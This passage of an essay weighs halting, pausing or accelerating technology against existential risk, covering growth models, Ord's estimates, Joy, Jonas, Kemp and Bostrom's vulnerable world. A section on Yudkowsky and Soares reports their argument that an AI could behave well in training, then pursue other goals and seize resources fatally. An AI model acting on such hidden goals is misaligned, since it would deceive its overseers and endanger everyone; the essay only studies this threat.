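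In both cases, richer societies are buying safety, but neither case concerns extinction. People also buy healthcare for themselves, whereas protection against extinction benefits everybody, whether or not they pay for it.

This argument is compatible with regulation, since much of the fall in risk happens because the planner imposes severe rules on dangerous technology. For some versions of the hazard equation, the best policy even permanently stops consumption growth, while technology keeps advancing and all the extra capacity goes into safety.

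### What a freeze or a pause would cost

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with technology growing at 2% a year, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. The simulation can start in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, which makes the present its 75th year. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match a figure from the Stern Review, the British government's 2007 report on the economics of climate change. They chose α and β partly to make the graph easy to read, so the results are not a forecast.

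On this path, the hazard rises for another 25 years, to roughly 0.17% a year, and then declines slowly. In the long run it falls by 0.4% of its value each year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Around nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, so the time of perils in this example lasts for centuries. The chance of surviving indefinitely, counting from today, is about 65%.

The economists then ask what would happen if technology advanced ten years overnight. Humanity would skip a decade in which the annual hazard rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%, for a cumulative hazard of 0.011. Multiplying the 65% chance of survival by e^0.011 gives about 65.7%, an increase of 0.7 percentage points.

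We can use the same figures to estimate the risk of a halt. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, since e^(−0.43) is 0.65. A world frozen at a risk of 0.1% a year would take 430 years to accumulate that much. After that, its chance of survival would be lower than the growing world's could ever be, and would keep falling towards zero.

A pause is much less dangerous. If technology stops for 50 years at today's hazard of 0.001 per year and then follows the same path as before, the pause adds 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 to cumulative risk and lowers the chance of survival from 65% to about 62%. The table gives results for pauses of other lengths.

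| Length of halt | Added cumulative risk | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65% |
| 10 years | 0.01 | 64% |
| 50 years | 0.05 | 62% |
| 100 years | 0.10 | 59% |
| 430 years | 0.43 | 42% |
| Permanent | No limit | 0% |

Aschenbrenner (2020) warned that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. With these numbers, the loss from a ten-year pause is a little over half a percentage point. Someone who expects the future to contain trillions of people may still call that substantial, but it is a small loss if the pause achieves anything useful.

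A pause could also be safer for people alive now. The risk of catastrophe over the next 50 years is about 5% with technology frozen and about 7% on the growth path, because there the hazard is climbing towards its peak. The frozen world's cumulative risk stays lower for more than two centuries, so the argument against halting depends on caring about what happens long after that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

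### Doubts about the time of perils

Carl Sagan and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have supported the time of perils hypothesis. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year forever, removing all risk for the next decade would add only about ten years to humanity's expected future. If the danger is temporary, as the hypothesis holds, getting through it could secure an enormously long future.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that supporters of the time of perils hypothesis have mostly asserted it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that its supporters have defended it "surprisingly little", which is partly why they built a model with a planner. The *Summary* of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* reports that he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, but not a good enough one. In Aschenbrenner's original model, the danger came from consumption, so a society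 rich enough to lose interest in consuming more could reduce the danger by consuming less. Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, consuming less would not necessarily make a society safer.

The economists reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that they believe the current model withstands the objection. They are right that the model now includes technology directly, since the hazard rises with *A* if precautions stay the same. But the planner still reduces the hazard by giving up consumption, and the assumption that β exceeds α guarantees that this works at every future level of technology.

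For some dangers that seems reasonable. A government can pay for disease surveillance, or forbid a profitable industrial process. It is less clear what a government could buy to protect people from a weapon that anyone can make at home from published instructions. Thorstad's objection remains as a doubt about β. Economic theory cannot settle it, because the answer depends on which technologies turn out to be possible.

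Trammell and Aschenbrenner also check other forms of the hazard equation. In one, each unit of production can have several independent safeguards, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. With the same growth rate and γ, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year, faster than in the main example. In another, the hazard equals A·x, so it rises with consumption, and no precaution can lower it without lowering consumption too. In that case, the chance of survival is zero however fast technology grows.

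The condition on γ matters too. The central value of 1.5 comes from ordinary macroeconomic research and might not describe how people will value consumption several centuries from now. If γ were 0.5 and the other values stayed the same, the hazard on the growth path would settle at 0.5% a year, and civilisation would last about 200 years on average from then on. A world frozen at 0.1% would last 1,000 years on average. Neither would survive forever, but most people would prefer the second. The bet on growth leaves out this difference because it counts only permanent survival.

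### If the planner does not exist

The model has one planner who acts for the whole world. This planner would never build nuclear weapons, since their purpose is to threaten people whose welfare the planner also cares about. Governments build them because other governments have them, and richer rivals can afford larger arsenals. Growing wealth may make everyone want more safety without making any government willing to disarm first.

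Safety from extinction also benefits people who have paid nothing for it. A country that funds a worldwide system for detecting pandemics pays the whole cost and receives a fraction of the benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade, about 0.06% of world consumption, would cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least a twentieth. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is much too low, because it leaves out regulation and spending that also serves other purposes. Still, Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments do far less than they should, even by conventional standards that give little weight to the distant future.

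To see how much the planner matters, suppose that nobody ever takes precautions, so *x* stays at 1 and the hazard grows by 2% a year from its present 0.1%. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both this world and a frozen one, but it is likely to come much sooner in this one. The risk over the next century is 27%, compared with 9.5% in the frozen world. Over two centuries it is 93%, compared with 18%.

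Reality is presumably somewhere between these extremes, since governments regulate dangerous technology, though badly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of growth. They think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the tendency of richer societies to spend more on safety. Their model leaves out how severe that failure already is, which may be its most important omission.

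### Which technologies stop

Everything above assumes that all technologies speed up or stop together. If they don't, the result can reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², however fast the dangerous technology grows. If dangerous technology grows like the square root of (1 + t), cumulative risk comes to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it accelerates to grow like (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, safety improves too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite, and nobody survives.

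Trammell and Aschenbrenner count protective knowledge as technology, so the halt that is dangerous in their model would also stop vaccines, monitoring and treaties from improving. Supporters of relinquishment would let these go on improving. Their position is close to a policy that Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say may do more good than speeding up or slowing down research in general, which is to discourage work on pathogens while supporting vaccines.

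*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can stop improving its AI systems and use its computing power for safety research instead. In the model, the systems already in use remain dangerous during the pause, but the risk from building stronger ones stops, and whatever the researchers learn makes every later system safer.

In Gan's scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to 8% if the company delays development by up to a year to study safety, then resumes at the original pace while continuing to use its spare computing power for safety. Gan took the numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The result also depends on safety research being productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

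*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same 75% and attributes half of it to state risk, which slower development would increase. Whether a delay helps then depends on how dangerous each stage is and how much researchers learn in the meantime.

The 50-year pause in the table had no benefit because the world followed exactly the same path afterwards. The pause adds 0.05 to cumulative risk and the path that follows adds 0.43, so work done during the pause would have to make every later year about 12% safer to offset the added risk. A ten-year pause would need to make later years only 2.3% safer. These are modest targets for decades of deliberate work, but people would miss them if they spent the pause waiting.

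### Whether danger stays constant when research stops

A permanent halt is fatal in the model because the hazard never falls. If safer procedures, more reliable treaties or longer experience reduced the hazard in a world with frozen technology by more than about 0.23% of its value each year, that world would be safer than the growing one.

Such improvement is unlikely to continue forever without new technology, since procedures can get only so good. But a small remaining hazard might take tens of thousands of years to cause a catastrophe, and there are other reasons to doubt that a halt would last that long.

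The hazard could also rise during a halt. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that freezing technology would freeze society too. It cites the movement against nuclear power, which did not campaign for coal. People still wanted more electricity, so blocking nuclear plants led to more coal burning. Similarly, a ban on new biotechnology would not stop existing techniques from becoming cheaper and more widely known. Politics might also be more bitter in a world without growth.

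In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of transition risk, by contrast, stopping completely is the safest course. Their December 2025 revision combines transition risk and state risk. They write that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In a passage from the revision that 2PM's *Strategy* quotes, they add that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. A permanent halt therefore would not minimise risk, but growth much slower than today's still might.

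### Whether growth will stop by itself

MacAskill worried less about a deliberate halt than about growth running out. One reason was that scientists find the easier ideas first, so keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more researchers. For a long time the number of researchers grew because the world's population was growing and more people were getting an education. The other reason was falling fertility. Many countries already have too few births to replace their populations, and if the rest follow, the number of researchers will eventually shrink while each discovery takes more of them.

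In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a slowdown could be nearly as bad as a halt. If technology improved forever but only by the same amount each year, then with the values in their example, the hazard would fall in proportion to t^(−0.2). After the first hundred years, it would take another 3,100 to halve, which is too slow for the total hazard over all time to be finite. Survival requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time, which steady percentage growth eventually does. The exact threshold depends on exponents that nobody knows, but the qualitative result supports MacAskill's concern.

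MacAskill's forecast assumed that people would do most of the research, though he allowed that advanced AI might change this. AI systems now do a growing share of it. Gan points out that better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. The AI Futures Project expects that, at full speed, AI would take about a year and a half to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly all mental work. If anything like that happens, a shortage of human researchers will no longer limit growth, and low fertility will matter much less for this argument.

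MacAskill's work has changed accordingly. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that governments should prepare now for the decisions they would have to make quickly if that happened.

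## The view that transformation is the greater danger

People who want to leave humanity as it is can point out that *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years of epidemics, ice ages and volcanic eruptions. If natural disasters had a good chance of ending the species in any given millennium, one would probably have done so long ago.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantify this idea in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assume that the rate of extinction risk from natural causes is constant, and calculate how likely humanity would have been to survive 200,000 years at each possible rate.

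At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about 6 in 10 million, so they reject any rate that high. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance is about 10%. They claim only "modest confidence" that the true rate is lower than this, because one-in-ten luck is not unusual. (The 10% is the chance of such a long record if the rate were 1 in 87,000. It doesn't mean that there is a 90% chance of a lower rate.)

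An earlier starting date gives a tighter bound. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, which gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year by the 10% standard, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, and 1 in 140,000 by the stricter standard. But these limits describe a lineage in which one species replaced another. *Homo habilis*, for example, lasted about 700,000 years and then disappeared. Someone who wants our own species to continue unchanged should probably rely on the 200,000-year figure.

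Natural dangers give us little reason to hurry. Even at a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, waiting another century for better asteroid defences would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the total risk.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

Only a species that has survived can study its own past. If humans needed about 200,000 years to learn to date fossils, anyone who dates fossils will find a record of human survival at least that long, however dangerous the world was.

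Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this worry by adding to the model a step at which a species becomes able to study its own past. In the simplest version, the step has the same chance of happening every year. Suppose it takes a million years on average, and species typically die out after 1,000. Nearly all of them then die out before they can study their past. The few that reach the step do so after only about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists find a short record. Our record is long, so it remains evidence against a high extinction rate. This version loosens the 1 in 87,000 bound only to about 1 in 53,000, however slow the step is.

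The record does lose its value if the step always takes about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, citing evidence of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that some human groups developed much faster than others, though art is a long way from science.

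They also check the bound against events that had nothing to do with our survival. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and mass extinctions happen about once every 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years. The worst of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

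### What survival since 1945 tells us

The main reply to the argument from survival is that for nearly all of those 200,000 years nobody had a weapon that could threaten the whole species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree, and apply their bounds only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Modern conditions can even make natural dangers worse, for example, if a government mistakes a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

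We can apply their method to the 81 years since 1945. An annual risk of about 2.8% (2.3 divided by 81) would give a 10% chance of surviving that long. By the standard that excludes natural risks above 1 in 87,000 a year, the record since 1945 excludes only risks above about 2.8% a year. The table shows how likely each record would be at several rates.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving 81 years | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
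|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.99% | 79% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 99.4% | 0.00006% |
| 0.1% | 92% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 44% | practically 0% |
| 2.8% | 10% | practically 0% |

Our survival since 1945 would be unsurprising if the annual risk of nuclear catastrophe were 0.1%, or even 1%. The record barely helps us distinguish between these rates, although the second is ten times as high. It is therefore weak evidence that we have already learned to live with nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that the danger is high either. We have no such record for technologies that haven't been built yet.

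### Ord's estimates

Without a useful record, people must rely on judgement. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. They conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones.

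Toby Ord, one of the three, estimated particular risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and human-made risk at about a thousand times natural risk. His estimates cover permanent collapse as well as extinction. He reexamined four of the risks in *The Precipice Revisited* in 2024.

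| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years (2020) | Direction of change (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters, all together | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
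| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | mixed |

Ord said that none of the four risks had "moved that far", and gave no new figures. Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was about to run out. Climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst path scientists had considered. For pandemics, companies had produced several vaccines against a new disease within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but risky research on pathogens continued much as before.

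Some readers find the nuclear figure surprisingly low. According to the New York Review of Books, Ord estimates that the blasts and fires of a full-scale war would likely kill about 250 million people. He thinks the cold and famine afterwards probably wouldn't end the species either, since a country like New Zealand could survive with most of its technology and institutions. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, argues more generally that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in all the environments where people live.

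If these figures are roughly right, they weaken the case against halting technology. Suppose a halt in 2020 had left only the first five risks in the table, which add up to 0.32% a century. The world would then last about 31,000 years on average, compared with 1,000 years at the 0.1% a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. This overestimates how long the world would last, because people could already engineer pathogens in 2020. But if a tenth of the risk from engineered pandemics had remained, the average would still be about 15,000 years. A permanent halt would eventually end in catastrophe, but humanity could take a long time to decide what to do next.

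Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds this range surprisingly narrow for such a speculative subject, and suggests that people may not know even the right order of magnitude. When someone ranks many uncertain estimates, those at the top are also likely to be there partly because they are too high.

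Other people's estimates of the risk from AI vary just as widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, while experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%.

### Joy's case for giving up some knowledge

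Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argues that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics pose dangers that earlier weapons did not. Building a nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which anyone can copy. Their products might also reproduce themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or a self-replicating machine could spread around the world from one release, even an accidental one.

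Joy considers whether we could keep these technologies and protect ourselves from them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a defence much like the microscopic police robots in Verdoux's example. Joy replies that such a system might attack living things by mistake, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He adds that moving into space would leave most people behind, and that the danger might follow those who went. He sees relinquishment as the only realistic choice, and describes it as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

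His model is the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them first does the hard part for its enemies. This is a good argument because it appeals to a country's own interests and doesn't require it to trust anyone.

But the precedent is narrower than Joy's proposal. The United States gave up biological weapons but kept the underlying biology, which has since become far more powerful. Giving up the knowledge itself would mean stopping research that people want for medicine and profit. Joy accepts that checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also proposes an ethical oath for scientists and hopes that they would report colleagues who broke it.

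In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies are inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. A government will also struggle to choose which fields to relinquish if experts can't tell which ones will become dangerous. Joy himself thought the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers, tiny machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had managed it by 2020.

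Joy also wanted to change the world as it was in 2000, by destroying all but about 100 of its nuclear weapons. He believed this would remove the threat of extinction from them.

### Jonas and the bad prognosis

Joy's case rests on forecasts. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when forecasts disagree about a technology that could affect humanity as a whole, we should give the bad forecast priority over the good one.

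One of his reasons was that evolution works in small steps and can continue despite many mistakes, while engineers make large changes quickly, leaving little time to correct mistakes. He also thought that people recognise evil more easily than good. Above all, he held that people may risk their own lives for a better life, but nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence or essential nature, because future generations cannot consent to the risk.

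As an exception, Jonas allowed a leader to risk everything to prevent a terrible future, though never to reach a wonderful one. Walker presents creating posthumans as a rescue, and Aschenbrenner presents growth in much the same way. Jonas's rule clearly forbids such a gamble if the present danger is small, but not if staying as we are is fatal. Applying the rule therefore requires an estimate of the danger we already face, as does applying later precautionary principles.

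Jonas's argument does have force against people who would accept a risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives or greater wealth. Many arguments for transformation cite both these benefits and safety, and Jonas would count only the safety.

### What people might lose by changing

Francis Fukuyama's worry in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) is political. He argues that human dignity depends on the whole set of human capacities and emotions, which he calls Factor X, rather than on any single ability such as reason or language. Because we don't fully understand how these fit together, he thinks we can't safely redesign one of them. He would allow medicine to treat disease, but wants governments to regulate attempts to go beyond treatment.

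In a 2004 essay in *Foreign Policy*, he applied this to human violence. He argued that people who were never aggressive couldn't defend themselves, and that people who felt no special attachment to their own group wouldn't be loyal to those close to them. The objection applies to moral enhancement as well as to Walker's posthumans, because a treatment that removed the causes of war might also remove things people value. It doesn't show that every improvement involves such a loss, since many people who are much gentler than others are also loyal friends.

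He also asked what rights enhanced people would claim over those left behind. Joy similarly feared that splitting humanity into "separate and unequal species" would threaten the equality on which democracy rests. Defenders of enhancement can answer that equal rights have survived large differences in strength and intelligence, but they might not survive differences between species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, which is a worrying precedent for unenhanced people.

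Erik Hoel has a more specific reason to expect trouble. In The Intrinsic Perspective, he starts from a rule in evolutionary biology, that a gene for altruism can spread when

rb + Be > c.

Here *b* is the benefit to other individuals, *r* is how closely related they are to the altruist, *Be* is the extra benefit to the whole group, and *c* is the cost to the altruist. Parents who design a child have little reason to accept the cost to benefit strangers. They might choose intelligence over empathy and athletic ability over bravery. If many parents did this, humanity would gradually lose traits that evolved because they helped groups survive.

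Hoel is guessing at what parents would choose, and some would surely want a kind child. But he is right that if parents are the buyers, nothing guarantees that enhancement will make people wiser and better, as Walker and Verdoux hope. In the earlier model, enhancement could raise both the number of people able to cause a catastrophe and the chance that each would cause one.

Hoel's deeper objection, which would hold even if nobody died, is that our moral ideas stop applying once minds become too different from ours. Murder, for example, would mean little to a being that can copy itself without limit. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which a future civilisation passes if it still has something of Shakespeare's plays in it and could still appreciate them. People who lived on other planets and no longer suffered from disease could pass, but unconscious machines could not, nor could a single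 mind formed by joining everyone's brains together.

Hoel admits that a human future would keep racism and nationalism, and might include religious wars or another holocaust. He accepts this because he thinks people love far more than they kill. A reader commenting on his essay replies that "being Human is killing us" because people care too little about distant consequences, and suggests editing that trait out.

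Hoel's argument is about which futures are worth having, so it doesn't help us judge which option is more likely to avoid extinction. Becoming inhuman could be a terrible loss, as he claims, even if Walker is right that staying human is dangerous.

### The case for banning superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone.

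Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into a program, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it will have later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar was a source of energy. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI could behave well in training but pursue something quite different once it has more options.

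Even if it didn't hate people, a superintelligence with such goals could seek the energy and materials we need to live, and it would be capable enough to take them. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they couldn't learn from the first failure of this kind because it would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to agree that nobody may build superintelligence. They would require international monitoring of any collection of more than a few AI chips, perhaps eight of the best chips of 2024, and stop research into more powerful AI methods. They don't want to halt technology in general, and even suggest making people more intelligent as a way to solve the problem eventually. Hoel would presumably dislike that suggestion.

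The step from unpredictable goals to everyone's death is the most disputed. Ord said in 2024 that AI systems have already learned a vast amount about human values from human writing, and that the remaining difficulty is "making them care". Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that the systems have learned this, since a system may understand what people want without wanting it too. Ord also saw some hope in language models not being inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions. This is less reassuring now that companies have turned them into agents.

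The case for a ban doesn't depend on their near-certainty. Ord's estimate of one in ten would be enough for many people. The frozen world still had a risk of 0.32% a century, and at that rate a 10% risk equals the danger of waiting about 3,300 years. At the other extreme, if the experts' 2% is the whole risk from superintelligence and the present hazard is 0.1% a year, the risk equals only 20 years of waiting. These comparisons count only survival, and Bostrom objects to a ban on the grounds that people now alive would also lose a great deal from the delay.

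In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said he would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. After a pause, development starts again by default, whereas a moratorium continues until society finds a good enough reason to lift it. He doesn't think humanity has yet established either that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the right to create it.

He also thinks that people underestimate how much moral opinion can change what others try to do. Between about 1880 and 1920, intellectuals widely assumed that once people could control the heredity of future generations, they would. Scientists later gained much of that ability, but hardly anyone uses it to design people or clone them, and preventing this has not required a worldwide system of inspectors. This is a useful answer to Kurzweil's claim that such developments are inevitable. But cloning a person offers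 little advantage to a company or an army, while many people expect superintelligence to offer an enormous one.

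## The view that institutions can make unchanged people safe

Sweden fought wars across northern Europe in the seventeenth century but has not gone to war with a neighbour since 1814, though nobody altered its people's biology in between. Some people conclude from cases like this that behaviour depends heavily on laws, customs and incentives, so humanity could become safe without redesigning itself or halting its technology. They disagree sharply about which institutions would achieve this.

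### Pinker and Kemp on the state

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for this view in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He thinks people have both violent and peaceful inclinations, and that circumstances determine which prevail. He attributes a long decline in violence mainly to states, commerce, wider sympathy and greater use of reason, and partly to women's growing influence.

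States matter because two neighbours who both want peace may still fight out of fear. Suppose that peace is worth 5 to each, a surprise attacker gains 10 while the victim loses 100, and each loses 50 in open war. Each then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 10 is better than 5 and losing 50 is better than losing 100. If a state imposes a penalty of 15 on attackers, attacking a peaceful neighbour becomes worse than keeping the peace. But someone who expects an attack will still fight unless the penalty is above 50, so a weak state keeps the peace only among people who already expect it.

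Commerce raises the value of peace, because people can gain more by trading with others than by killing them. Sympathy widens as people read, travel and learn how others live. Reasoning helps people see a feud as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win, and makes it harder for them to claim that their own tribe deserves special treatment.

Pinker doesn't think any of this is guaranteed. In an essay published by the Cato Institute, he writes that Enlightenment ideals always compete with tribal loyalty, deference to authority and magical thinking. His mechanisms also suit ordinary quarrels better than existential risks, because punishment doesn't deter an attacker who wants to die and states have no government above them.

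Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, thinks states and their elites are the source of the danger. Pinker's argument about the state comes from Thomas Hobbes, who held that people without a ruler would live in constant fear of one another. In a 2025 interview about his book *Goliath's Curse* on the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp says there is "no evidence to support this", and that ancient rulers told similar stories to justify their power.

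Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a society built from dominance hierarchies, in which some people rank above others and enforce their position with violence. In Rome, for example, masters dominated slaves, men dominated women, and the rich dominated the poor. He argues that hunter-gatherers usually prevented such hierarchies by mocking, expelling or, as a last resort, killing anyone who tried to dominate the group.

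According to Kemp, three conditions allowed Goliaths to develop. The first was lootable resources, which rulers can see, steal and store. Grain ripens in plain view and keeps for years. People in New Guinea began farming at roughly the same time as the Egyptians, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which are harder to store, and never formed a state. The second was weapons that a small group could monopolise, such as bronze swords. The third was "caged land", which people could not easily leave. Resilience explains that where people could leave, groups often fled from a rising strongman.

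Kemp therefore shares Pinker's premise that the same human nature can produce very different societies. He also thinks that collapse can be an improvement, and The Tyee (2025) reports his claim that people ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. Ikenberry (2026), reviewing the book in Foreign Affairs, lists inequality, corruption and territorial overreach among the causes Kemp gives for such collapses.

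Kemp sees three possible futures. He thinks the most likely is that states and companies keep racing for weapons, resources and status until they cause a nuclear war or something worse. In another, technology removes these threats but gives rulers surveillance and autonomous weapons that would make their power very hard to resist. He thinks the least likely is that people break up concentrated power and build democratic global institutions.

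Kemp would start with citizens' juries, groups of randomly chosen people with authority over dangerous decisions. He believes a jury would have refused to allow the first atomic test in 1945, because Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb and scientists couldn't rule out igniting the atmosphere. But Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that calculations before the test had indicated the atmosphere would not ignite. A jury that heard this during a war with Japan might well have approved. A jury also has no authority over a rival country's laboratories. Still, Kemp is right that the people who decide to take such risks often gain far more from them than the people who share the danger.

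### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom's 2019 paper is mainly about technologies that existing institutions could not handle. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back once we have drawn it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

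Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck, because their materials turned out to be hard to produce. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery, governments could not have kept the secret for long, and hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

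- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are selfish, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

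Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive such an event, so the hypothesis might be true even if the risk of extinction were small. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

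The paper distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
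| 2b | Many people each gain from doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than ours | Global governance, with enforcement in each country |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people decide to use it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

Bostrom finds the remedies from the earlier sections inadequate. He thinks halting all technology is unrealistic and would itself count as an existential catastrophe. He also thinks changing people's motives would do little about type 1 risk. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce that risk by only 5% or 10%.

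This seems to conflict with the earlier model of many capable people, in which halving *p* halves a small risk. Bostrom's figure is lower because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five powers of ten, and that there are just enough attackers to reach the top of the range. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only about 0.3 powers of ten (log₁₀ 2), which prevents 0.3 out of 5, or 6%, of the possible disasters. Changing motives would help more with type 2a, where a few governments hold the power.

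That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates very effective policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of world output. But if one attacker anywhere could cause a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to take part, so someone would have to compel governments that refused.

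He also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. After decades of effort, they had achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, even though all sides accepted the threat was real. If a blog post explained how to misuse a new discovery, governments might have only days to respond. They could instead build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused.

Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build it. He says his argument is one reason in favour, and he has left out most of the reasons against. He also suggests more modest steps, such as background checks for some laboratory workers, or having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA so fewer people need their own synthesis machines.

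### Tyranny as the price of protection

Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government might never allow experiments with better alternatives. In the 2022 essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that such a government would probably increase existential risk overall.

One of his arguments is that states caused the events that have come closest to killing 15% of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A world government might end wars between countries, but governments have also killed very many of their own people.

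His other main argument is that a government can't police the world unless it stays in power, so it has reasons to crush dissent and to suppress any technology that might strengthen its rivals, even a harmless one. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's own examples include an AI that monitors everyone and a nuclear arsenal in the hands of the world government.

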